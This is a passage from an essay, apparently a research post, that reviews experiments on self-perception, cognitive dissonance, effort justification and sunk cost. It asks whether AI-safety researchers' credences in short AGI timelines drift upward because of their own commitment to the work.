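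Bem reasoned that if the students were only inferring their attitudes from their conduct, outsiders with the same information should make the same inference. He described one condition of the experiment to each outsider and asked them to estimate the student's attitude. Their estimates followed the same pattern as the students' own reports.

This shows that the information was enough to produce the pattern, but not that the students used it. A colleague can infer that a man who skipped lunch is hungry, but the man knows it without inference. Later studies also found that observers do not always reason as Bem supposed. In *Attitude change and attitude attribution* (1973), Calder, Ross and Insko paired each participant with an observer, who watched them do a dull task and then praise it insincerely. The observers' estimates matched the participants' real ratings closely in most respects, but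 they attributed the least enjoyment to people who had been free to refuse, whereas Bem's logic implies that freely given praise should be the most convincing. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focus on the person see an inner motive, while those who focus on the situation see an outside reward.

### Testing for discomfort

If attitudes change because people want to get rid of discomfort, they should change less when people can blame the discomfort on something else. People do misjudge where their feelings come from. In an example from JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, men who had just crossed an unnerving suspension bridge were more likely than other men to telephone the woman who had interviewed them, apparently because they mistook some of their agitation for attraction.

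Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, applied this idea to essays. They gave 77 male first-year students a pill with no active ingredient. The students then wrote essays against their own views, some by choice and some not. One group expected the pill to make them tense, another expected it to relax them, and a third expected no side effects. Among students who expected no side effects, those with a free choice changed their attitudes more than those without. This difference disappeared among students who expected tension and grew among those who expected to relax. A student who merely infers his attitude from his essay has no reason to take the pill into account, so the result favours dissonance over self-perception.

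However, the study is too small to support much. It had six groups of about 13 students. To show that the pill altered the effect of choice, Zanna and Cooper had to compare two differences between groups, and with groups that small, those differences would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations apart to be statistically significant. Even if blaming the pill removed the whole effect of choice, an experiment this size would detect that about one time in seven, assuming the effect is a d of 0.51, the lower of the two averages from the meta-analyses of induced compliance.

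Other experiments also point to some kind of bad feeling, though its link with attitude change is uncertain. In *Dissonance arousal*, the 1983 paper whose first experiment the 39 laboratories later tried to replicate, Croyle and Cooper measured the skin conductance of another 30 men. Those who had freely written against their own view showed more signs of arousal but did not change their attitudes. In *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus* (1990), Losch and Cacioppo used a different source of misattribution to address the criticism that a pill's existing unpleasant associations could influence how people interpret their feelings. They concluded that people change their attitudes to relieve negative feeling, not arousal as such.

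Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) proposed that both theories were right, but about different acts, depending on how far the act is from the person's own view. Self-perception, the paper suggested, explains attitude change when people endorse a position within their latitude of acceptance, the range of positions they find acceptable, including some they would not have picked themselves. Dissonance explains it when they endorse a position within their latitude of rejection, the range they find unacceptable.

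To test this, they gave some participants an outside stimulus to blame for any discomfort. Among these participants, those who freely endorsed a position they found unacceptable changed their attitudes no more than people given little choice, apparently because blaming the stimulus removed the pressure to change. Those who freely endorsed a position they found acceptable still changed their attitudes, so discomfort seemed unnecessary for attitude change in their case.

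Both this experiment and the pill study measured attitude change by comparing people who had a choice with people who had little or none. In the replication with 3,822 participants, that difference was almost exactly zero. If choice had no effect in the 1970s either, the pill had no effect to remove, and the results were noise. The replication also counts against Bem. On his account, students who had simply followed an instruction should have inferred less from what they wrote, because the instruction explains the essay just as 20 dollars explains a lie. Vaidis and colleagues also object to self-perception because the essay writers reported discomfort, though Fazio and colleagues would expect discomfort in students who argue for a policy they reject.

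The division between near and far acts is still a reasonable hypothesis, but there is little direct evidence for it. Experiments that don't rely on freedom of choice provide better evidence that people infer their attitudes from their conduct.

### Defending answers they never gave

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed people pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter presented the rejected face as the one they had picked. Many people did not notice and explained why they preferred it. The researchers called this choice blindness. People who don't notice the switch have no conflict to resolve, so dissonance can hardly account for their explanations.

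Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used the method on political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, in experiments with 140 and 232 participants. People at Lund University marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish policy, including one on whether the state should take schools back from local councils. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so that a supporter of a policy appeared to be an opponent. Half of the participants only had to read out each position, while the others also had to explain it. Anyone could press a button to correct an answer.

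Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A few minutes later, they rated the same policies again on paper. On a 100-point scale, their ratings for the altered items had moved 12 to 13 points further towards the false answer than their ratings for the unaltered items. The tablet had selected at random which answers to alter, so the alteration must have caused the difference. Nearly all of the movement came from answers that participants had accepted, and part of it remained a week later.

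The pattern fits Bem's condition that inner cues must be weak. In the second experiment, people's average confidence had been 77 out of 100 in the answers they later corrected and 58 in those they accepted. But confidence did not predict how much an attitude changed, so uncertainty seems to have contributed more to people accepting the false answer than to their attitudes changing afterwards.

Giving reasons may also have contributed. Among accepted answers, opinions shifted by about 17 points when people had only read the position out, and by about 10 points more when they had explained it. Strandberg and colleagues take this as evidence that inventing reasons strengthens the change. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of them (56% against 46% in the second experiment), so those who still accepted a false answer may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Across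 all altered answers, accepted or not, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically reliable. How long people spoke also made no difference to the shift in accepted answers. The evidence here is therefore stronger for self-inference than for an extra effect of giving reasons.

The main difficulty in applying this to researchers is that the participants had received false information about themselves. A participant who trusts the tablet has good evidence that they held the opinion minutes earlier, and Strandberg and colleagues regard the later change as a reasonable response to misleading evidence. They suggest that participants may have averaged their memory of the original answer with the conflicting answer on the screen. A researcher who looks back on two years of work on short timelines did do that work, and can be mistaken only about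 what it shows about their beliefs.

### Small requests and cached selves

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk raised this possibility in 2009 in *Cached Selves*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place. They argue that people form a picture of themselves from what they remember saying and doing, and then go on believing what fits that picture. They offer self-perception as one of two explanations of the 1-dollar result. The other is a wish not to be the kind of person who lies for a dollar.

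They worried about their own circle. People who work for a cause say things to attract newcomers, befriend donors and keep colleagues cooperative, and their beliefs are then likely to move towards what those listeners want to hear. To compensate, they suggest, for example, that someone who spends time with "singularitarians", people who expect smarter-than-human AI to transform the world, should somewhat distrust their own impressions on the subject. This example mixes self-perception with the influence of colleagues.

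Much of the case for self-perception rests on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. In the best-known experiment, by Freedman and Fraser, fewer than one in five homeowners agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their garden, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign two weeks earlier. Accepting the tiny sign may have led them to see themselves as people who care about safe driving.

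The typical effect is much smaller. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard et al., 1984) pooled the experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of people agree overall, that is a difference of 17 percentage points, compared with nearly 60 in the road-safety experiment. The effect also appeared only for requests that served some social good. The paper did not find a larger effect when the first request took more effort, even though more effort should reveal more about the person.

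Other evidence fits Bem better. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people 1 dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. Those people were less likely than unpaid signers to describe themselves as altruistic, and two days later they were less willing to help with a food drive. The payment gave them another explanation for having signed. But self-perception was only one of six processes that Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, had identified as able to affect compliance in these experiments. Others included conformity and commitment. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the usual foot-in-the-door effect in people with a clear idea of who they are, which fits poorly with a theory in which people infer what they are like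 from their conduct because they are unsure.

These experiments measure what people agree to do next, so they are better evidence that one step into AI safety leads to another than that it makes an AI scenario seem more likely to them. A 2021 update to *Cached Selves* notes that most studies of priming, a related effect in which a passing cue supposedly affects later behaviour, had probably failed to replicate. It advises readers not to adopt the post's strategies because of the studies the post cites.

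### A written and an unwritten credence

Self-perception theory fits the researcher who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving within three years better than dissonance theory does. Few people can find a precise probability for this by introspection. Many would be comfortable with anything from 10% to 30%, so the internal cue is weak. Working on short timelines also endorses something the researcher already accepts, that the scenario deserves attention. In Fazio and colleagues' terms, the work lies within the latitude of acceptance, where attitudes can change without discomfort.

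Suppose Ines and Tom both take jobs preparing for short timelines because their work would matter ten times as much if timelines were short. Before she starts, Ines writes down her estimate that short timelines are 15% likely, along with her reason for taking the job. Tom would give about the same estimate if asked, but nobody asks, and he writes nothing down. Two years later, a journalist asks each of them how likely short timelines are. Ines can look up her estimate and consider whether anything she has learned since should change it. Tom has to come up with a figure on the spot, and one of the most obvious facts available to him is that he has spent two years preparing for short timelines.

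The earlier table of 1,000 qualified people gives an idea of what Tom might infer. Those who entered the field had an average credence of 37%. An outsider who knew the field well, but knew nothing about Tom except that he works on short timelines, would guess that his credence is 37%. If Tom is in the outsider's position, he will guess the same. Going from 15% to 37% takes evidence that is about 3.3 times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false, and Tom has seen no such evidence.

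If everyone in the field reasoned this way, the 80 believers would drop from 50% to 37% and the 40 doubters would rise from 10% to 37%, so the average would not change. A survey that reported only averages could therefore miss substantial changes in individual estimates. Self-perception raises the average only if people infer too much from their conduct. They might, for instance, forget how many doubters join because of the leverage argument, and assume that anyone who does this work must put the scenario at 50%.

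Tom could protect himself by remembering why he took the job. With a leverage of 10, the work makes sense at any credence above 9%, so his choice is weak evidence of what he believes. With a leverage of 2, the work makes sense only above 33%, so if he believes he acted sensibly, he would infer that his credence is at least that high. Both theories therefore predict more drift when the leverage is low. They also assume that people allow for outside reasons for their actions, but the students who wrote on instruction apparently did not.

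Dissonance theory and self-perception theory disagree about the effect of writing down the number. Greenwald (1975) sets out their opposing predictions for experiments that remind people of their original attitude. A reminder should increase dissonance by making the inconsistency more noticeable, but it also strengthens the inner cue, so people should rely less on their conduct to infer their attitude. Ines wrote down both a number and a reason, so a proper test would compare writing only the number, writing only the reason, and writing nothing.

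| Written down beforehand | Dissonance predicts | Self-perception predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15% | More drift | Less drift |
| Only the leverage reason | Less drift | Less drift |
| Both | Unclear | Least drift |

Greenwald doubted that tests of this kind could settle the dispute. If people who wrote down only the number drifted less, a defender of dissonance theory could argue that a recorded 15% is hard to abandon, and that these people relieved their discomfort in another way, perhaps by raising their estimate of the leverage.

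In practice, the disagreement matters less than whether people consult what they wrote. The participants in Lund had marked their answers on a tablet shortly before they accepted the opposite ones. Memory is a poor substitute for a record because, as Strandberg and colleagues note, people whose beliefs have changed tend to remember their old beliefs as closer to the new ones than they were. So Tom may sincerely tell the journalist that he has always put short timelines at about a third.

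Tom's drift is also hard to measure, because that requires a number from before he started, and asking him for one gives him the kind of record that Ines has. A survey could avoid showing him his answer later, but he might still remember it. If Bem's theory is right, studies that follow researchers from the start will tend to underestimate drift among colleagues who have never had to give a number.

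### When the inference is reasonable

People can correctly infer what they believe from their own conduct. Before taking the job, Tom may have spent months reading papers and talking to people who build AI systems, and formed an overall judgement that he never put into words. If that judgement was closer to 30% than to the 15% he would have said aloud, his decision to move city may reflect it better than his first answer to a question. When he later says 30%, a survey would record a rise, but his belief would not have drifted, because he would only be reporting more accurately what he already thought.

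The inference goes wrong when the conduct had other causes. People take jobs because they like the team, need the salary or want to live near a partner, and these reasons are easy to forget once the work becomes routine. Tom can check by asking whether he would have taken the job with a credence of 15%. If so, having taken it gives him no reason to think his credence was higher.

Even if his choice did express a judgement, it is evidence only of that judgement, and he can easily count the judgement twice. Suppose his reading doubled the odds he gave the scenario, raising its probability from 15% to 26%, and he took the job partly for that reason. If he later recalls the reading and also treats the choice as separate evidence that doubles the odds again, he will end up at 41%. The right answer is still 26%, because the choice was a result of the reading.

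## Effort justification and the value of costly things

Researchers who commit to an AI scenario usually make sacrifices for it. They may learn skills that have little use elsewhere, accept lower pay or move away from friends. Under effort justification, people value something more because it was hard to obtain, so these sacrifices could themselves lead researchers to value the work more.

Effort justification is easy to confuse with sunk commitment, which Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied in 1985. Someone who queues for three hours outside a restaurant and then finds the food wonderful may be justifying the effort. Someone shows sunk commitment if they have queued for an hour, learn that the wait will be another two, and stay because of the hour already spent. Effort justification changes how good the meal seems, while sunk commitment affects whether the person stays in the queue and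 how confident they are that the wait will pay off.

Effort justification leads people to value their work more, whereas a credence is a judgement of how probable something is. Effort justification can therefore raise people's credence in a scenario only if they go from valuing the work to thinking the scenario more probable.

### The embarrassment test

People who went through a hard initiation often think highly of the group they joined. Selection could explain this, because only keen people put up with a hard initiation. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, removed this selection effect by assigning people to initiations at random.

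They recruited 63 college women for group discussions on the psychology of sex. A third of the women first had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the male experimenter, supposedly to prove they would not be too embarrassed to take part. Another third read five milder words, and the rest joined without a test. The experimenter said nobody had to take the test, and only one woman declined. He also said the existing members had joined before the test was introduced, so that the women would not feel close to them over a shared ordeal.

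Each woman then listened through headphones to a recording that she believed was a live meeting of her new group. The discussion was about sexual behaviour in animals, and Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted one another and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion on nine scales and the speakers on eight, each from 0 to 15.

| Average rating per scale (0–15) | No test | Mild test | Severe test |
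|---|---|---|---|
| The discussion | 8.9 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| The speakers | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.2 |

Across all the scales, the difference between the severe and mild tests has a Cohen's d of about 0.7, similar to the effect of payment in the spools-and-pegs experiment. With only 21 women in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3. The difference was clearer for the discussion than for the speakers, where it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

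Aronson and Mills derived their prediction from dissonance theory. A woman who has humiliated herself to join a group, and then finds the group tedious, can decide either that the test was not so bad or that the group is better than it sounds. The first option is easy after a mild test and hard after a severe one, which would explain why the mild test made no difference. Self-perception offers another explanation, since a woman who remembers what she put up with could infer that she wanted to join. Effort justification is therefore partly an application of these two mechanisms, and any doubts about them apply to it too.

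Simpler explanations were also possible. The women who took the severe test may have felt relieved that it was over, or found the discussion pleasant by contrast. The explicit passages may also have made them more interested in the topic. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) tried to rule out these explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*. According to the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments*, they used electric shocks instead of embarrassing words. Some participants received the shocks as a condition of joining a group, and others for an unrelated reason. Relief and contrast should affect both sets of participants, but stronger shocks made the group more attractive only to those who received them to join.

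The effect also seems to depend on whether people are rewarded for their effort. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) repeated the 1959 experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. A severe initiation affected the rewarded and unrewarded participants differently. A researcher who is well paid for difficult work, or has a good argument for doing it, may therefore respond to the difficulty differently from one who has neither.

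### Effort in therapy

People in therapy work towards a goal over weeks, so their effort is more like a researcher's than a few minutes of embarrassment is. In *Reducing fears and increasing assertiveness*, the psychologist Joel Cooper described effort justification as a process in which working towards a goal makes the goal more attractive. He suggested that this could explain some of the benefit of psychotherapy.

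Axsom and Cooper tested the idea on people who wanted to lose weight, in *Cognitive dissonance and psychotherapy* (1985). They invented two treatments, one using demanding mental tasks and the other easy ones, all unrelated to weight. A control group received no treatment. After three weeks, the people who had done the demanding tasks had lost slightly more weight than the others. The difference was larger after six months, and some of it remained after a year.

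Axsom and Cooper proposed that the effort made losing weight matter more to people, who then behaved accordingly. If so, the effect can outlast the effort by many months. But a demanding programme may also look more like real treatment than an easy one, and people who expect a treatment to work may try harder with their diet. We can't tell from weight alone whether the demanding tasks made people value the goal more or made them more confident of reaching it. The difference matters for belief drift, because an expectation is much closer to a credence than a preference is.

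Axsom and Cooper's account also requires that people choose to make the effort. A dissertation, *The effect of dissonance reduction in psychotherapy*, tested this by giving 36 people with a fear of snakes different amounts of choice over their treatment. All the groups improved, and choice made no difference. This is weak evidence against a role for choice because the sample was small. Even if split into only two groups of 18, it would give about a 30% chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5). The participants also received flooding, a therapy in which people face what they fear, which could itself have produced most of the improvement in every group.

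### Hazing and solidarity

Anthropologists have long suggested that hazing, the harsh or degrading treatment of newcomers, binds people to a group. Researchers cannot test this by surveying established members, because hazing may drive out those who were never very attached. They have to follow newcomers instead, which few groups that haze would allow.

In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's induction, which lasted about ten weeks. According to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*, recruits completed five anonymous surveys about how harsh and how fun the induction was and how attached they felt to the group. Cimino and Thomas measured attachment in seven ways so that critics could not say they had picked the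 wrong kind.

The recruits grew closer to one another and to the fraternity, but the harsh treatment contributed little. In The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), Cimino describes small positive links between the severity of hazing and solidarity that were "dwarfed" by the influence of fun.

This is a reasonably fair test of effort justification, since the recruits had chosen to join. However, the surveys may have missed some of the effect. As Aronson and Mills pointed out, people can also justify an ordeal by deciding that it wasn't so bad. A recruit who does this will report less harshness, and perhaps more fun, along with a strong attachment to the fraternity. Solidarity that the ordeal produced would then appear in the analysis as an effect of fun. To avoid this, researchers would need a measure of harshness that doesn't depend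 on the recruits' opinions, such as recorded hours of punishing exercise.

Some evidence gives more support to the idea that hazing strengthens attachment to a group. Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues (2005), in *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, asked 269 members of student sports teams, fraternities and sororities about their initiations. Harsh treatment and fun each predicted how important the group was to them. But the students were recalling past initiations, so the result could reflect selection or rosy memories. Cimino and Thomas, in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* (2026), still describe the rigorous evidence that hazing builds solidarity as minimal.

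### Conscripts and volunteers

A 2025 preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, considers the hazing research together with studies of military conscription and concludes that neither forced nor effortful participation leads people to justify what they went through. Draft lotteries are a good test of the claim about conscription because they decide at random who is liable to serve. Their results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests.

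Argentina chose its conscripts by the last three digits of their identity numbers, and they served for at least a year. In *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,133 men more than two decades after the last of them could have served. Conscription had made men more likely to say that military service should be mandatory, as effort justification would predict. But it had also made them more authoritarian, more belligerent and readier to support coups, and none of these changes obviously helps to justify a hard year in barracks. The researchers attribute the whole pattern to conscripts absorbing military culture from the people around them. Only 6% of the men they contacted replied, although the proportion liable to serve was almost the same among respondents as in the population.

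American studies of the Vietnam War do not show that conscription made men more favourable to it. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men from the same school year and found that those with low draft numbers, who were more likely to be called up, had more negative views of the war, according to Good Authority's summary of their 2011 paper. The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal* attributes this to the prospect of service rather than service itself. Because the men had not yet served, they had no effort to justify.

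In *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (2018), Davenport, Green and Hanson surveyed men more than 40 years after the draft lotteries and found that draft risk had no appreciable effect on a wide range of political attitudes. But many men with unlucky numbers never served. Suppose an unlucky number raised a man's chance of serving by 20 percentage points and service shifted attitudes by half a standard deviation. The average difference between unlucky and lucky men would then be only a tenth of a standard deviation, which a survey could easily miss.

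None of this fairly tests a theory about voluntary effort. A conscript can explain his service by saying that the law required it, so dissonance theory does not predict that he will justify it by coming to like the army.

That defence assumes that choice determines whether people justify what they do, but in the 39-laboratory replication, choice made no difference when students wrote essays. A defender of effort justification can argue that choice matters more for long ordeals than for short essays, but would need evidence from long ordeals. The hazing study is more relevant to AI researchers than the draft studies are, because fraternity recruits and AI researchers both choose what they take on. It suggests that any effect of effort outside the laboratory is small.

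### From value to probability

Suppose that effort does make researchers value their work more. To get from there to belief drift, they would have to reason, perhaps without noticing, along these lines:

1. My work is valuable.
2. My work is valuable only if the scenario is likely.
3. So the scenario is likely.

The second step is false for anyone who accepts the leverage argument, since they think the work can be worth doing even if the scenario is unlikely.

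In the earlier example, a researcher who assigns a 15% probability to short timelines expects 1.5 units of value from a year of work on them. Suppose years of effort make the work feel twice as valuable, so that a year of it seems worth 3 units. The researcher can explain that feeling in several ways.

| How the researcher explains the higher value | Credence | Value if timelines are short | Value either way | Expected value |
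|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effort | 15% | 10 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The scenario is likelier | 30% | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| The work would achieve more | 15% | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| The work is worthwhile in itself | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 3 |

Only the second row involves belief drift. The third may still involve a mistake about how much the work can achieve, but it doesn't change how probable the scenario seems. The fourth may not be a mistake, because people are entitled to enjoy what they do.

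The second step is closer to the truth for a researcher who thinks the leverage is only 2, because the work then makes sense only at a credence above 33%. The same goes for someone who has never heard of the leverage argument and assumes nobody should prepare for unlikely events. Both could reason validly from an inflated sense of the work's value to an inflated probability for the scenario.

Effort justification is also harder to apply to the takeover scenario because, in Cooper's account, effort makes a goal more attractive, and the goal of a researcher who works on takeover is to prevent it. Taken at face value, effort justification would make prevention seem more important, but it gives no reason to expect takeover to seem more probable.

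None of the studies described here measured how likely people thought an event in the world was. Aronson and Mills asked whether a discussion was interesting, Axsom and Cooper measured participants' weight, and Cimino and Thomas asked about attachment to a fraternity. Even in the Argentine survey, which has "beliefs" in its title, most of the questions were about what governments and citizens should be allowed or required to do.

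A simple experiment could test whether effort changes what people believe or only what they value. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a gruelling or an easy course in flood rescue, with the same information about floods in both. They would then ask how useful the skills were, how much the volunteers liked the group and how likely a serious flood was in the next ten years. If the gruelling course raised the first two ratings but not the third, effort would have made volunteers value the course and the group more without making them think a flood was more likely.

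### Three years of training

Suppose Leila gives short AI timelines a 15% chance and spends three years learning to design containment systems that would be useful only if timelines are short. The training is badly paid and takes up most of her weekends. By the end, she might highly value the skill, the colleagues who trained with her or the scenario in which the skill would be useful.

She will probably prize the skill because she worked to obtain it. People tend to value even furniture they have assembled themselves more than the same furniture ready-made, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. But in three years of practice she also learns things about containment that an outsider can't see, so some of her new respect for it may be deserved. Aronson and Mills excluded this kind of learning from their experiment by using a test that taught the women nothing about the group, but a comparison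 of trained and untrained researchers could not exclude it.

Some evidence supports the idea that Leila will prize her colleagues. The laboratory experiments on initiation found that people liked a group more after suffering to join it, but the fraternity study suggests that her attachment will depend much more on whether she and her colleagues have a good time together.

No experiment directly supports the idea that Leila will come to think short timelines more likely. Her credence could still rise indirectly, through her colleagues. In laboratory experiments with 74 men and 37 women, Keating and colleagues found that an uncomfortable induction made people rely more on the group's opinion. Suppose Leila's colleagues put short timelines at 37% on average, like the researchers in the earlier table, and she averages their view with her own. If she gives their view a weight of one fifth, her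 estimate is about 19%. If hard training raises that weight to two fifths, her estimate is about 24%, although neither she nor they have learned anything new about AI.

Those extra points would be belief drift, because they come from what she went through rather than from evidence that her colleagues are good forecasters. In a survey, they would look like ordinary social influence. They depend on her colleagues being more confident than she is. In a team that accepted the leverage argument and put short timelines at 10%, the same training would lower her estimate from 14% to 13%.

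## Sunk commitment and confidence after investing

People who have invested money or effort in something tend to keep going with it. Economists hold that what has already been spent shouldn't affect the decision, because it is gone whichever option a person chooses. In some experiments on sunk costs, unlike those on effort, people also estimated probabilities, and those who had invested sometimes rated the chances of success higher than those who had invested nothing.

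A researcher who has worked for years on an AI scenario could be subject to the same effect. In most of these studies, though, people became more confident that their own project would succeed. If the project is to prevent a catastrophe, more confidence in its success is a reason to think the catastrophe is less likely.

### The plane that radar can't detect

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put 10 million dollars into developing a plane that conventional radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling its own undetectable plane, which was faster and much more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish their plane. Another 60 students read that the company had built nothing and that an employee suggested spending 1 million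 dollars on such a plane, despite the same competitor. Only 10 said they would do it.

Arkes and Blumer then gave the two stories to new students and asked for the plane's chance of financial success. The 76 students whose company had already invested gave an average of 41%, and the 82 whose company had not gave 34%. The difference is barely statistically significant, with a Cohen's d of about 0.32. Evidence 1.35 times as likely under success as under failure would shift the odds by the same amount. That shift would move a researcher's probability from 15% to 19%, about as far as the tuition-fee essays would on the earlier calculation. These students, however, were judging a probability rather than a policy they liked or disliked.

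Good judgement may explain part of the seven points. Most of the engineering problems have been solved for a plane that is 90% complete, but none for one that an employee has only suggested. The first plane also cost 10 million dollars and the second 1 million, so students may have pictured the second as cheap and inferior. Arkes and Blumer tested this by raising the cost of the suggested plane to 10 million dollars, and found that exactly as many students as before were willing to build it. However, they tested only the decision to invest, not the estimated chance of success.

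The students also hadn't spent anything themselves. In a field experiment with real money, Arkes and Blumer had a university theatre sell season tickets, in random order, at the full price of 15 dollars or at a discount of 2 or 7 dollars. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with either discount used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably. Paying more therefore seems to have increased attendance for about six months, but not after that. Nobody asked the ticket holders how good they expected the plays to be, so we can't tell whether paying more raised their expectations.

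### Confidence as a cause or an excuse

People might continue investing because they have become too confident, or they might decide to continue for some other reason and then become more confident to justify the decision. The sunk cost might also produce both the persistence and the confidence, with neither affecting the other. Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, ran two experiments to find out which of these happens.

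In one experiment, 148 students read a version of the plane story. Half of them also read that the company's marketing department, which had a very accurate record, gave the plane a 34% chance of success. If overconfidence is what keeps people investing, then students who were told the probability should be much less affected by a sunk cost.

| | Average estimate of success | Chose to invest |
|---|---|---|
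| 90% already spent, no figure given | 38% | 24 of 37 |
| Nothing spent, no figure given | 30% | 7 of 36 |
| 90% already spent, told 34% | 37% | 26 of 37 |
| Nothing spent, told 34% | 35% | 11 of 38 |

The sunk cost raised the share of students who invested by 45 percentage points when they were not given the marketing figure, and by 41 points when they were. Students who knew the figure mostly kept to it when estimating the plane's chances. Many of them still invested more in the plane, so they did not need to overrate its chances to continue.

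The table is less clear about the estimates themselves. The gap between 38% and 30% is of borderline statistical significance, and when Arkes and Hutzel analysed all four groups together, they found no reliable differences in estimated success. A trusted figure plausibly stops people from inflating the probability, but this is not certain. If it does, the 15% that Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, wrote down before starting work may help her too, although it is only her own opinion and doesn't come from a department with a record of being right.

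In the other experiment, students imagined that they had spent either 10% or 90% of the research money. Half estimated the plane's chances of success before deciding whether to spend the rest, and half afterward. Among the 230 students in the analysis, estimates averaged 50% before the decision and 57% after it. Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people raise their estimates to justify a decision they have already made.

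This explanation applies only to students who decided to invest, because only they had a reason to make the plane look better. Those who decided to stop could have justified themselves by making it look worse, so their estimates should have fallen after the decision, or at least not risen. But the averages of 50% and 57% include both kinds of student, and the analysis found no reliable sign that the timing of the question affected them differently. The experiment shows that people gave higher estimates when they answered after deciding, but it is much weaker evidence that they did so to defend an investment.

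Students gave a plane that received the remaining money about the same chance of success whether 90% of the funds were already spent (68%) or only 10% (69%). The larger sunk cost raised their estimate only for a plane that got no further money, from 29% to 51%, which makes sense because a nearly finished plane may succeed without it. Every student in this experiment had spent something, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between investing a little and investing nothing. But it doesn't support the idea that confidence keeps growing with investment, as one might fear for a researcher ten years into a career.

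### At the racetrack

A bettor can't influence the race they bet on, much as a researcher has little influence over when AGI arrives. In 1968, Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racetrack how likely their horse was to win. Those who had just placed a bet were more optimistic than those about to place one, according to *The Effects of Coherence-Based Reasoning on Betting Decisions* (Brownstein, 2003). The horses hadn't changed in between, so Knox and Inkster took this as evidence of cognitive dissonance.

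In *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they agreed to play a game of chance. The results strongly supported Knox and Inkster's finding. Games of chance are a useful check because players have no form to study, so they can learn nothing about their prospects between the queue and the counter.

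If sunk commitment raises confidence, a larger bet should raise it more. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, asked 129 bettors at a West Virginia racetrack about their confidence shortly before or immediately after they bet. Confidence was again higher after the bet, but people who had staked more than 5 dollars were not significantly more confident than those who had staked less. The study could easily have missed a modest effect of the amount, because it had so few bettors and each chose their own stake. Still, the result fits the plane experiment, in which having spent 90% of the money instead of 10% made no difference to the chances of a funded project. Making the decision seems to matter more than the amount committed.

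Aaron Brownstein suspected that confidence also rises before people commit, and tested this in three online studies, published with two colleagues in 2004. Participants studied charts about four horses in a simulated race, rated each horse's chance of winning three times on a 15-point scale, bet on one, and then rated all four again. A winning bet earned extra tickets in a cash lottery. In all three studies, ratings of the horse that participants eventually chose rose before the bet and rose again after it, while ratings of the other horses barely changed.

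Dissonance theory, at least as Festinger stated it, does not predict the earlier rise, because people who haven't yet decided have nothing to justify. Brownstein's explanation is that people try to make their thoughts fit together while they decide. If they have a good impression of one horse, they give more weight to favourable facts about it and less to favourable facts about its rivals, which improves the impression further. On this view, a slight preference can grow into a firm conviction without any new information.

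But these ratings are open to the same objection as Brehm's product ratings, that a choice can reveal a preference without changing it. Someone who gradually comes to prefer one horse will bet on it, so its ratings will have risen even if neither deliberating nor betting distorted their judgement. In one condition of Brownstein's third study, 43% of participants ranked their eventual choice first at the start, 62% just before the betting page, and 80% just after it. Some participants probably decided on the betting page, where they could see the charts.

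Brownstein's study can't separate the effect of betting from the effect of further thought, because every condition included a bet. Brownstein would have needed a group that rated the horses a fourth time without betting. The racetrack interviews have a similar weakness, because people in the queue may still be undecided, while everyone leaving the window has settled on a horse. This is less of a problem for the fair study, but it would still apply if the least hopeful visitors walked away at the last moment.

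In Brownstein's studies, ratings of the chosen horse rose among experienced bettors, who had bet on at least 20 races and considered themselves knowledgeable, as well as among novices. Brownstein concludes that experts inflated their rating of their favourite more than novices did. But the comparison he reports shows only that experts rated it further above the other horses on average, which could mean that people who can read a racing form see bigger differences between horses.

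If confidence does rise before a decision, studies of AI researchers could miss much of the increase. A baseline survey on their first day in a job would come after they had spent weeks comparing offers and talking themselves into one. A better baseline would be a credence they gave before they knew the job existed.

### Money spent or work nearly finished

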